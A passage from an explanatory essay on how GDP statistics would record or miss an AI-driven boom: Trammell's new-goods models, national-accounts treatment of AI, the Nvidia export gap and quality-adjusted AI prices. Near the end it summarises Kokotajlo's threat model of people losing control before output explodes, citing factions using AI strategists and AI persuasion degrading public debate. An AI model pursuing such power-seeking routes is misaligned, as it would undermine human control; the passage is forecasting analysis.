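The example includes 14 years of explosive growth, which statisticians would notice. If the boom had lasted only 5 years, good 1 would have kept 22 percent of spending, and GDP would have kept growing 22 percent a year. After a 10-year boom, GDP growth would be 5 percent a year. The new good also slows GDP growth by a constant factor of 67, so if growth in good 1 kept accelerating, GDP growth would accelerate too. If there is a limit to how much wellbeing good 1 can provide, however, its share of spending shrinks towards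 zero, and GDP growth falls to zero even if output of good 1 approaches infinity.

### Food and string quartets

In the earlier example of food and string quartets, which Trammell and Jones also use, growth slows without a boom beforehand. Food grows 5 percent a year and quartets 1 percent, and people can get only a limited amount of wellbeing from either.

In a simple case of their formula, c units of a good provide 1 − 1/(1 + c) points of wellbeing, which approaches 1 as c grows. The marginal utility is 1/(1 + c)², so spending on the good is proportional to c/(1 + c)². Suppose that people have 10 units of food each, and quartets have just reached 0.1 units per person.

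| Years later | Food's share of spending | GDP growth | Wellbeing with quartets | Wellbeing without quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 3.0 percent | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 27 percent | 2.1 percent | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 7 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.5 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.21 | 1.00 |

After a century, GDP has grown about 4.5-fold in the economy with quartets. Without quartets, it would have grown 131-fold, as fast as food, but people would have had exactly the same amount of food.

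Trammell extends the list of goods. Output of food grows 5 percent a year, quartets 2.5 percent, haircuts 1.67 percent, and the nth good 5/n percent. If people invent n goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/n percent, because spending ends up on the slowest-growing good. Each invention makes people better off but lowers long-run growth, so the best of these futures is the one with the lowest growth.

Yet in this world, higher GDP would still be correlated with better lives across countries and over the centuries, as it has been in ours. So we can't use that correlation to judge whether a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth.

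### Every good becomes free

In the examples so far, one slow-growing good eventually holds back total growth. Measured growth can also stay constant when the output of every good explodes in turn.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described how a good's share of spending rises and then falls over its life. A new good has a small share because it is expensive and few people buy it. The share grows as long as sales rise faster than the price falls, then shrinks once people have nearly as much as they want. Trammell cites the economist James Bessen, who documented this pattern in several important categories of goods. *The Canterbury Tales* is at the end of this process. Anyone can open as many copies as they like in a browser, but people spend their money on new books.

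Goods in the model are numbered along a continuous line by the year they become free, so good 3 becomes free in year 3 and good 3.5 half a year later. Until then, a unit costs i dollars, where i is the number of years left, so a good that will be free in six months costs 50 cents. Someone who has x units of a good gets 1 − e⁻ˣ points of wellbeing from it. Everyone has 25 cents to spend.

1. One more unit of a good is worth e⁻ˣ and costs i. People spend their money so that e⁻ˣ ÷ i is the same for everything they buy. With a budget of 25 cents, this ratio works out at exactly 1.
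2. People therefore buy x = −log(i) units of each good. This is zero when i is 1, so nobody buys a good that is more than a year away from being free.
3. Since i falls by one each year, the quantity of the good rises by 1/i units a year. Its growth rate is 1/i divided by −log(i).
4. Spending on the good is its price times its quantity, or i × −log(i). Multiplied by the growth rate, this is exactly 1 for every good.
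5. Adding this up over all the goods with less than a year to go gives 1. Dividing by total spending of 0.25 gives GDP growth of 4, or 400 percent a year.

| Time until free | Price | Units bought | Spending | Growth in quantity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | $0.90 | 0.11 | $0.09 | 1,055 percent |
| 0.5 years | $0.50 | 0.69 | $0.35 | 289 percent |
| 0.1 years | $0.10 | 2.30 | $0.23 | 434 percent |
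| 0.01 years | $0.01 | 4.61 | $0.05 | 2,171 percent |

The spending figures average 25 cents across all the goods people buy. Just before a good becomes free, its output grows thousands of percent a year, but people spend almost nothing on it. GDP growth stays at 400 percent forever.

The 400 percent figure depends on the assumption that a good becomes free one year after its first sale. If that took 200 years, the same economy would grow 2 percent a year. The model can therefore explain why growth has stayed steady while one good after another became abundant, and Trammell tentatively suggests that something like it helps explain the near-constant growth of the richest economies. But if AI shortened the time from 200 years to 20, GDP growth would rise from 2 percent to 20 percent a year. In this model, GDP growth depends on how fast new goods replace old ones, not on how fast the old ones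 multiply.

### A steady flow of new goods

GDP can grow exponentially even if no single good's output explodes. Suppose a new good appears every ten years and takes 5 percent of spending for a decade, while its quantity rises 50-fold and its price falls to a fiftieth of its starting level. Its quantity then stays constant while its price keeps falling, and the next good takes its place. The quantity of everything else never changes.

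By the rule for goods with a constant spending share, each new good multiplies GDP by 50 to the power 0.05, or 1.22. With one new good each decade, GDP grows 2 percent a year. It rises 7-fold after a century, with ten new goods, and 50-fold after two centuries, with twenty. Adding goods at a constant rate therefore makes GDP grow exponentially.

*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) proves a general version of this result. New goods must keep arriving, but their number per year can stay constant. Each good must also become cheaper relative to newer goods as it ages, and people must spend only a limited amount on very old goods. Measured growth then settles at a constant positive rate, even though no good's quantity or quality grows exponentially.

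The growth is still real. In Horii's model, the equivalent variation grows faster than measured GDP, which captures only part of the benefit of new goods. It can even become infinite, as it does for the Golden Horde.

At 2 percent a year, real GDP would rise about 400 million-fold in a thousand years. In Horii's model, it could do so without the economy making 400 million times as much of anything, so limits on the planet's supply of steel or energy would not imply that growth must stop long before then.

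### Why would new goods grow slowly?

The argument that growth stays ordinary depends on output of new goods growing more slowly than output of old ones, but for many new goods it doesn't. Trammell acknowledges that output of semiconductors, a recent invention, has grown much faster than output of musical performances. He gives two reasons why growth might still be slower in a future with more new goods.

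The first is that researchers have to divide their time between more goods. If a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity in one good by 5 percent a year, and their work on one good doesn't help with others, they can raise productivity in each of n goods by only 5/n percent a year. Some standard growth models use this to explain why growth hasn't accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen greatly.

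The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose productivity growth in each good is proportional to the research done on it, and AI raises total research effort 100-fold.

| Number of different goods | Growth in each good, and in GDP |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 500 percent a year |
| 10 times as many | 50 percent a year |
| 100 times as many | 5 percent a year |
| 200 times as many | 2.5 percent a year |

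To keep growth where it was, AI would have to increase the variety of goods by as much as it increased research.

The second reason is learning by doing. Manufacturers get better at making something by making a lot of it, but they make little of a new good while it is still expensive. Output of a good that is past the prototype stage may therefore grow faster than output of a newly invented one.

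Neither reason is fully convincing for an economy that runs on general-purpose robots. A better robot would raise productivity in making nearly every good at once, so researchers would not have to start again with each one. Robots can also increase output without any research, as in the AK model. To slow growth, a new good would have to depend on something harder to multiply than robots. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell suggested an advanced product, perhaps involving nanobots, that has to be made in many successive steps. Such a product would hold back measured growth if people could not make up for a shortage of it by consuming more of other things. This is possible but speculative, since nobody has invented such a product.

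### Is this just the Baumol effect?

Jess Riedel, the physicist who valued modern transistors at their 1949 price, raised several objections in the comments on Trammell's 2025 post, the first being that the argument is the Baumol effect under another name. Riedel showed this with a version of the first example in which good 2 exists from the start and productivity grows faster in good 1 than in good 2.

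Anyone could make good 2, but at first nobody buys it because people still value good 1 more. Once they have enough of good 1, they start to spend on good 2, and GDP growth falls towards the growth rate of productivity in good 2, even without any automation or invention. If productivity grows 10 percent a year in good 1 and 1 percent in good 2, GDP growth falls from 10 percent towards 1 percent.

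Even if AI made both kinds of productivity grow five times as fast, GDP growth could end up lower than before. If this happened just as people started buying good 2, GDP growth would jump from 10 percent to 50 percent and then fall towards 5 percent. It would take about 44 years to fall below 10 percent, so this economy would also have a long boom first.

Riedel's second objection was that this version relies on a coincidence. In it, growth slows because people reach a certain point in their preferences, and they would have to reach it just when AI automated everything. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide, since productivity gains from AI should affect spending much as earlier gains did.

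Trammell was happy to call the effect "basically Baumol", but he stressed that people who use the Baumol effect to predict slow growth after AGI nearly always point to goods that only humans can make. Others can then reply that few such goods seem to matter much. That reply doesn't apply to Trammell's examples, because growth slows in them even without such goods.

He disagreed more about timing. He agreed that GDP growth would reliably rise a lot if AI only sped up what people were already doing. But technology that can automate everything would probably also make new products possible, so full automation and new products would tend to arrive together. Growth of 30 percent a year also makes an economy several orders of magnitude larger within a few decades, and a change in what people want could come at any point in that expansion and still slow growth.

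Riedel answered that automation normally means making existing things more efficiently, whereas Trammell's example assumes that good 2 is impossible without it. Riedel could think of only one thing that an economy could never produce without full automation, even given unlimited time: a human painting of a fully automated economy. Riedel therefore sees the uncertainty about GDP growth as mostly uncertainty about preferences, which we can learn about by asking ourselves what we want. If some people want to explore the Andromeda galaxy or build computers the size of Jupiter, and keep spending heavily on such projects, GDP should grow fast until physical limits stop it.

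The point about ambitious projects seems right to me. A single group with unlimited wants and a growing share of income could keep measured growth high, because the spending-share weights would shift toward what that group buys. Asking ourselves what we want is less promising, because nobody in 1500 could have predicted how much of their income people would one day spend on electricity, air travel or cancer treatment.

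Trammell said he was arguing only that slow growth is possible. He would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation. He also noted that new goods would speed up growth if their output grew faster than average. In the Epoch AI interview, he said it would be "pretty weird" if the effect kept growth near today's rate indefinitely. He found it more believable that measured growth could stay moderate for a while after the world started to look remarkably different.

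### Growth without prosperity

GDP can also grow explosively without people becoming much better off. Trammell gives the example of the oceans turning into orange juice. The oceans hold about 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, and at a fixed base-year price of $2 a litre, that much juice would be worth more than 20 million times world GDP. The loss of the world's fishing industry would barely reduce the total.

Chain-weighting would avoid this if statisticians followed the fall in the price of juice in small steps, but chained GDP can also grow explosively with little gain in wellbeing. Suppose robots raise food output 30 percent a year for 25 years in the food economy without quartets. Food is the only thing to buy, so real GDP rises about 700-fold, but wellbeing rises only from 0.91 to just under its limit of 1. An AI boom that produced vast quantities of today's goods and few new ones would look like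 this.

Governments could raise GDP growth by making people worse off. If growth were slow because people spent most of their money on string quartets, banning quartets would speed it up. Trammell points out that banning paid human work or beach rentals would do the same in an economy where spending had shifted to those things.

Horii describes another way measured GDP can diverge from wellbeing, in which people buy new goods only because they are new. People lose interest in older goods, as they do with clothes that go out of fashion. In the most extreme version, wellbeing stays constant forever while measured GDP keeps growing, and GDP grows faster when goods go out of fashion faster. Advertising that draws people to newer products can therefore raise measured growth even if the products are no better.

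### How likely is slow growth?

Trammell gives rough probabilities for how high growth will eventually go, counting only rates sustained long enough for the economy to grow at least tenfold.

1. He gives about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and the human touch.
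2. In the remaining two thirds of cases, machines can make everything, or enough to substitute for whatever they can't make. His central estimate here comes from the octopus argument and is 6 or 7 orders of magnitude above today's growth rate (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). His middle 50 percent range runs from 1 order of magnitude to 12.
3. That range leaves a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, even with everything automated. The total chance of this is ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔, or one half.

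The upper end sounds stranger than it is, at least if the growth rate means the percentage increase over a full year. Starting from world growth of 3 percent a year, the figures correspond to these doubling times:

| Peak growth compared with today | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 million times (7 orders of magnitude) | 20 days |
| A trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) | 10 days |

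If the rate compounds continuously instead, as in the first example, a trillion times today's rate would mean doubling in less than a millisecond. A sizable economy couldn't double that fast, since light travels less than 300 kilometres in that time. The top of the range therefore depends heavily on how one defines the growth rate.

In the earlier Epoch AI interview, Trammell thought it more likely than not that growth would rise tenfold within 50 years, and gave about even odds that it would rise much further. He has since become slightly less confident about a tenfold rise, but the two forecasts cover different periods.

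The one half overstates the chance that everything is automated and growth stays ordinary, because two thirds of it comes from cases in which some scarce good holds GDP back. Trammell gives only about a one in six chance (¼ × ⅔) to a future in which machines can make everything that matters and growth still peaks at ten times today's rate or less. New goods could keep growth within that limit, but so could slow adoption or international regulation. Most of that range would still be far from ordinary, because it includes world growth of 10 or 20 percent a year.

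## What would statistical offices record during an AI boom?

The growth rates in Trammell's models come from a perfect index that tracks every price and quantity. Statistical offices work from company surveys, customs forms and monthly price lists. They would record an AI boom only where somebody reports a payment, and their accuracy would depend on how well they could adjust the price.

### Where AI enters GDP

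What a use of AI adds to GDP depends on who pays for it and why.

| Activity | Treatment in the national accounts |
|---|---|
| A company builds a data centre and fills it with chips | Investment, minus anything imported |
| A developer trains a model | Investment in software or research |
| A person pays for a chatbot | Consumption |
| A law firm pays for a chatbot | Intermediate input, which counts only as part of the price of legal services |
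| A person uses a free chatbot | Nothing |

An intermediate input is something a firm buys and uses up in making something else, like a baker's flour. Suppose a tax accountant charges a client $500 and pays $50 of that to an AI company for help with the return. GDP includes the $500 but doesn't add the $50 again. If AI then lets the accountant do twice as many returns and the price falls to $250, statisticians who track the price of a tax return will correctly record more output per dollar. GDP will include the gain from AI, but it will appear as higher productivity in accounting. If AI instead makes the return more accurate and the price stays at $500, statisticians will probably record no gain.

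A widely reported Goldman Sachs estimate relies on this rule. According to Fortune (2025), the bank's economists calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, mostly unmeasured because a semiconductor counts only when somebody buys a final product such as a laptop. Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* gives the recorded part as $45 billion. The missing $115 billion is about 0.4 percent of one year's US GDP. The rule about intermediate goods does not explain a gap that large well, because a chip that goes into a data centre counts as investment straight away. The way the accounts treat imports explains more of the gap.

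### Why a data-centre boom adds little to American GDP

An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds about $500 to US GDP. Statisticians subtract the import because the $1,000 of consumption includes work done in China. Computer equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, so if all of it were imported, a $1 billion data centre would add only about $250 million to US GDP.

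The third quarter of 2026 looked much like this example. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that the buildout had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The total is about 0.6 percent if it includes the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose.

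Imports cancel out worldwide, because one country's imports are another's exports. But some of the value of AI chips is missing from every country's accounts.

### The Nvidia-sized hole

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) began with the suspicious fact that American investment in computing equipment had nearly tripled since 2023, to roughly $400 billion a year, while net imports of the same equipment had risen by almost the same amount. According to the official figures, the computer hardware boom was adding roughly nothing to American output, although the most profitable company in the supply chain was American.

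Nvidia designs chips in the United States but doesn't make them. Epoch AI follows one chip through the accounts with round numbers.

1. Nvidia pays contractors abroad, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, $10,000 to make the chip.
2. Nvidia sells the finished chip, still abroad, to a foreign server maker for $40,000.
3. The server maker builds it into a server and sells that to an American data centre for $50,000.

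Nvidia has added $30,000 of value and foreign companies have added $20,000.

| Per chip | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's part) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Statisticians subtract the $30,000 as an import because it is part of the imported server's price, but they don't record it as an export. US export figures for goods come from customs forms, and the chip never crossed the American border on its way to the server maker. The $30,000 isn't in the export figures for intellectual property either, because TSMC doesn't pay Nvidia for the design. Another category covers goods that American firms buy and resell abroad, but only if they are resold in the same condition, and contractors turn bare silicon into packaged chips between Nvidia's purchase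 and its sale.

Apple also designs products in America and has them made abroad, but this doesn't create the same gap. It usually sells phones to Americans after they arrive in the country, so only the factory's price counts as an import. When it sells abroad, its foreign affiliates send the profit home as a payment for intellectual property.

Epoch AI estimates the missing value from the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States. By this measure, official figures have understated recent US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the gap would reach almost 2 points a year by the end of 2028. That projection is much less certain than the estimate for today, because a gap of 1.8 points would require Nvidia's US profits to rise by roughly $600 billion in a year, when they totalled about $120 billion before tax in the year to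 January 2026. The understatement of growth depends on how fast the profits rise, so if they levelled off, measured growth would be right again, although the level of GDP would still be too low.

The income side of the accounts offers a rough check. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up wages, profits and taxes, so it includes Nvidia's profits. It should equal GDP but never quite does. BEA reports that real GDI grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, against 4.3 percent for GDP. The gap is in the expected direction but is smaller than 0.3 points. It is weak evidence either way, because GDI has its own errors. For example, Americans underreport their incomes to the tax authorities. In early 2026, GDI was 0.9 percent below GDP.

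Taiwan's accounts correctly leave out Nvidia's profit, so gross world product omits it too. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth refers to world output. If the threshold were applied to the official total, the omission would make it harder to reach.

### When the price of intelligence falls tenfold a year

A company may improve its chatbot every few months while still charging $20 a month. Suppose total spending on AI services doubles in a year while the price of a given level of ability falls to a tenth. If statisticians treat the subscription as an unchanged service, they will record a constant price and a doubling of real output. If they adjust fully for quality, they will record the fall in price and a 20-fold rise in real output.

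The difference affects total GDP substantially only once AI is a large part of spending. The next table assumes that AI keeps a constant share of final spending, its price falls tenfold in a year, and nothing else in the economy changes.

| AI's share of final spending | GDP growth with no quality adjustment | GDP growth with full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0 | 1.2 percent |
| 2 percent | 0 | 4.7 percent |
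| 5 percent | 0 | 12 percent |
| 11.4 percent | 0 | 30 percent |

In the last row, the same economy is either stagnant or growing explosively, depending on how the statistical office adjusts one price.

The price is falling even faster than that, according to the best available estimate. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. It tracks the cheapest price per million tokens (word fragments) within each tier of performance on standard tests. The price at a fixed level of performance fell about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. Models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so customers needed more tokens for the same question. Adjusted for this, the price fell 94 percent a year, or 16-fold. By comparison, statisticians regard a quality-adjusted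 fall of 20 to 30 percent a year in semiconductor prices as an outlier.

Korinek and McKelvey use this price index, and a slower-falling one for training, to calculate an "AI GDP" for the United States.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GDP at current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

In 2023 dollars, the AI sector's quality-adjusted output in 2025 was $31 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy produced that year, although the sector's actual size was less than 1 percent of GDP. Adding the $31 trillion to the rest of GDP would repeat the mistake of valuing today's transistors at 1949 prices. AI's contribution to GDP growth is its own growth rate weighted by its small share of spending. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains passed straight into final output, they would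 have added about 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

Those upper bounds are high. They appear to come from comparing whole years, and the Fisher index gives a large result when a quantity rises 27-fold between one link of the chain and the next. If the same change were spread evenly through the year and linked monthly, the gain would be less than half as big. Test scores also don't translate directly into economic value. Many people use a powerful model for tasks an older one could do, and firms may get little more out of a model that is 16 times cheaper if cost was never what held them back. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that mismeasurement of AI is now large enough to move the headline figures much.

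They do expect this to change if AI starts to replace workers across the economy. Better semiconductors made workers more productive, so the gains were limited by what people could do with them. If AI can do the work itself, customers may compare its price with a wage instead of with the price of last year's model. The price would then fall more slowly, and output that GDP now barely captures could start to appear in it abruptly. Spending on AI computing gives this slight support, because it has more than doubled each year while the price fell. Wentworth argued that a revolutionised good fades out of GDP when spending on it falls as it gets cheaper. But the spending estimate includes computing that developers use for their own research, so it is weaker evidence of customer demand.

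The consumer price index for software and accessories rose 17 percent in the year to June 2026, the largest increase on record, according to Charles Schwab (2026). Some of the increase reflects real scarcity, because demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory and other components. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after decades of decline.

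Part of the measured rise in software prices may be a failure to adjust for quality. A Federal Reserve note (2026) explains that price indices have estimated the value of a program's new features from the discount on the old version when a new one comes out. A subscription that gains AI features every few weeks has no old version left on sale, so if its price goes from $100 to $117 and the new features are worth $17, the index shows 17 percent inflation even though the quality-adjusted price has not changed. The Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* (2026) puts core inflation at an annual rate of 4.35 percent in March 2026 before any correction, and lower after each of several corrections for quality and for mismatched categories.

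Revisions to software prices have already changed measured growth. BEA first estimated US third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3 percent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices.

### Why official statistics register a transformation late

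Even good price data would not show how AI was changing the economy. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics record a transformation only after long lags, because statisticians first have to update their classifications, their surveys and sometimes their concepts. If national accounts had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown factories buying more steam engines and selling more cotton, but tracking the rise of the factory system itself would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

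Statistical offices already have trouble measuring the use of AI. Surveys usually lump purchases of AI services in with other software, and many firms get AI inside products they already had, such as search engines and office programs. Two British surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but did not ask how much they spent on it or what they used it for. If a newspaper replaced its junior writers with AI and kept a few editors to check the copy, official figures would show fewer people in the occupation "journalists and newspaper editors" but not that the job had changed.

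The gains from such changes eventually appear in the national accounts as total factor productivity. This is the growth left over after statisticians subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so it can't show where the gains came from.

Some gains from AI would appear in the statistics as falls in output. Statisticians often value public services by what they cost to provide. If AI cut the cost of processing a million benefit claims from $100 million a year to $10 million, the public would get the same service, but measured output would fall 90 percent. Coyle and Poquiz expect something similar in private markets, at least in the short run, when a chatbot replaces a visit to a doctor or lawyer.

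### Free AI and work that moves into the home

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. Coyle and Poquiz cite 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service in 2025, fewer than 4 percent of its roughly 400 million weekly users. They list three ways to value free use: the cost of providing it, the price of the paid version, or experiments that pay people to go without it, as GDP-B does.

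Valuing free use at $20 a month per user gives a total of about $92 billion a year worldwide, less than a tenth of a percent of world output. That figure is too high if many free users would stop using the service rather than pay. An experiment would measure the consumer surplus directly. If 150 million Americans valued free chatbots as highly as the median user valued Facebook in 2016 and 2017, about $38 a month, the surplus would be $68 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of US GDP. Korinek and McKelvey think that the surplus from AI probably exceeds recorded revenues by a wide margin, but even then it could be small relative to the whole economy.

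Free AI could hide 30 percent growth in a single year only if its value to each American adult rose by about $3,200 a month. No chatbot is worth that much to most people today, but a free service that replaced a family's doctor, lawyer and teachers might be.

Robots raise the same problem for physical work, and their contribution to measured GDP depends on who owns them. Suppose a cleaning company charges a household $200 a month for a robot's work. GDP then includes $2,400 a year. If the household instead buys the robot for $6,000 and keeps it for ten years, GDP includes $6,000 once, an average of $600 a year, for the same cleaning. This is because national accounts don't impute rent for household appliances, as they do for owner-occupied homes.

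When households use their own robots for work they used to pay others to do, that work drops out of GDP. This lowers measured growth while the shift is under way. Once most households own robots, GDP is still lower than it would otherwise be, but its growth need not be, because if the number of robots rises 30 percent a year, purchases of robots will rise about as fast.

Some statistical offices publish separate estimates of household production, but Coyle and Poquiz point out that these are based mostly on the value of the hours people spend on it. A household that does 10 hours of chores a week, valued at $15 an hour, is recorded as producing $7,800 a year. If a robot takes over 8 of those hours, recorded production falls to $1,560, even though all the chores still get done.

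### AI firms that mostly trade with each other

Korinek and McKelvey describe the AI sector as an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells AI services back to it. In 2025 the sector produced about $110 billion of model training and $164 billion of services. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour gives the $251 billion in the earlier table.

If AI firms grew enough to trade mainly with each other, the effect on official GDP would depend on what they bought. Suppose their sales in a year are:

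- $100 billion to households
- $300 billion to each other, for chips and models that they will use for years
- $600 billion to each other, for AI services that they use up at once

GDP includes $400 billion, since the $600 billion is an intermediate input to the other sales. An AI sector that spent most of its income on expanding would appear in GDP almost in full, as in the robot model, because new capital counts as investment whether or not any person benefits.

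National accounts are weak at measuring the value of what firms make for themselves, because statisticians usually value it at cost. A model that cost $1 billion to train enters the accounts at $1 billion even if it turns out to be worth $50 billion, and the rest appears only as the developer sells services over the following years. Korinek and McKelvey would treat models as a separate category of capital. The international accounting rules adopted in 2025 go part of the way by making AI a distinct type of software.

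### What the latest figures show

US growth of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 was the fastest in three years. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). One quarter is limited evidence. *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two* (Wolfers, 2026) found that revisions as large as this quarter's 0.9 points happened in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, or about 13 percent.

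Productivity has also picked up. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and 2.1 percent over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). BEA has since raised its estimate of GDP, so these figures may be revised up too. Since late 2019 productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect a fall if machines were replacing workers, but it could have other causes.

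Analysts attribute little of this to people using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. Furman sees a small gain in productivity, but only "if you squint". Capital Economics, a consultancy, estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026).

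The output missing from the accounts is also too small to hide explosive growth. Including Nvidia's missing profits would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth, and including free chatbots would probably add less. Even with Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of 4 percentage points added, American growth in 2025 would have been well under 10 percent.

### Which gaps can offices repair?

The easiest fix is to count AI purchases separately from other software. Statistical offices could ask firms what they spend on AI, or use administrative and payment records. This would show which industries were using AI and how intensively, but it would not change total GDP.

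International guidelines already called for closing the Nvidia gap by counting such sales as American exports, and the IMF's 2025 revision does so more explicitly, but the United States hasn't adopted this approach. BEA told Epoch AI that the necessary information isn't on customs forms or available from other sources. In 2014 it also faced objections that counting goods made overseas as exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing home. Epoch AI suggests recording the markup as an export of intellectual property instead, which would avoid that objection but break with the international standard. Either change could take years, since BEA needed five to implement the previous set of UN guidelines.

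Statistical offices could build better price indices for AI, because developers publish their prices and researchers constantly test the models. Deciding how much a better test score is worth to a buyer is harder, and reasonable answers differ enough to change measured growth by whole percentage points once AI accounts for a few percent of spending. Coyle and Poquiz suggest adding customer ratings and usage data, much of which belongs to the AI companies.

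Free use and household work will probably stay outside headline GDP. Offices can put them in satellite accounts, which are supplementary tables that follow the same framework without changing the official total. BEA has already done this for the digital economy. Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account for AI that starts from computing power instead of sales, so it would automatically include free use. They want the work to start soon, because statisticians took decades to get from the first proposals for treating research as investment to published figures. During a delay of two decades, an economy growing 30 percent a year would expand about 190-fold.

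## What could be tracked instead of GDP?

A finance ministry can keep using GDP to forecast tax revenue, because taxes fall mostly on the sales and incomes that GDP counts. Someone who wants to know whether machines are replacing workers, lives are getting better or people are losing control of AI needs other measures. Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP for every purpose. He suggests energy use as a measure of how fast a civilisation is using up the resources within its reach. For wellbeing, he would combine interest rates with the value of a statistical life. He tentatively accepts GDP as a measure of how fast people will feel the world is changing.

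### Power can shift before output does

Researchers who study AI risk often use world output to date the arrival of advanced AI. One definition of transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling the transition to advanced AI slow if world output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

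Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks that gross world product (GWP) is a poor yardstick for such questions. What matters for safety, he argues, is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both that loss and a growth explosion, but they need not be the same advances, and the delays could differ by years. He describes several ways in which people could lose control first:

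- An AI might cost $1 million a day to run. That is far too expensive for replacing ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay it for a brilliant strategist.
- Companies need years to design new products and build factories, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.
- Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so it would add little to output.
- AI tools for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on how to manage AI.

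Growth could also rise too suddenly to serve as a warning. If companies took years to deploy one generation of robots while research advanced rapidly, world growth could jump from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period of 30 percent growth in between.

Kokotajlo's historical example is colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Gross world product was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. An observer who relied on it would not have noticed the transformation until long after the balance of power had changed.

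A critic replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700, citing population, which roughly tracks total output when income per head changes little.

| Yearly population growth | World | UK | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.09 percent | 0.14 percent | 0.11 percent |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18 percent | 0.39 percent | 0.13 percent |
| 1700–1820 | 0.41 percent | 0.76 percent | 0.28 percent |

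Even 0.14 percent a year was fast by older standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while common guesses put the actual increase at around 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that his figures for gross world product showed similar rates in several earlier centuries. But he agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better gauge than world output, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

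Kokotajlo's main argument against relying on gross world product (GWP) requires only that seizing power may take different abilities, and less time, than speeding up a whole economy. He would rather track small AI failures that serve as warnings, how varied the leading AI systems are, how many projects share the lead, how worried people are and how strange the world has become. These signs bear more directly on the danger of an AI takeover than GWP does, but no statistical office collects them, and people will disagree about what counts as strange.

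### Energy use

Energy use can be compared across centuries without a price index, because a joule is the same amount of energy in 1500 and in 2050. Growth between two dates depends only on the totals at those dates. Energy totals also show how close an economy is to physical limits. Sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries roughly 10,000 times the energy people use. Energy use growing 2 percent a year would match that in about 465 years, or in about 35 years if it grew 30 percent a year.

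Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows two energy series for the United States. Growth in total energy consumption was around its historical average in July 2026, while growth in electricity generation was slightly higher than usual.

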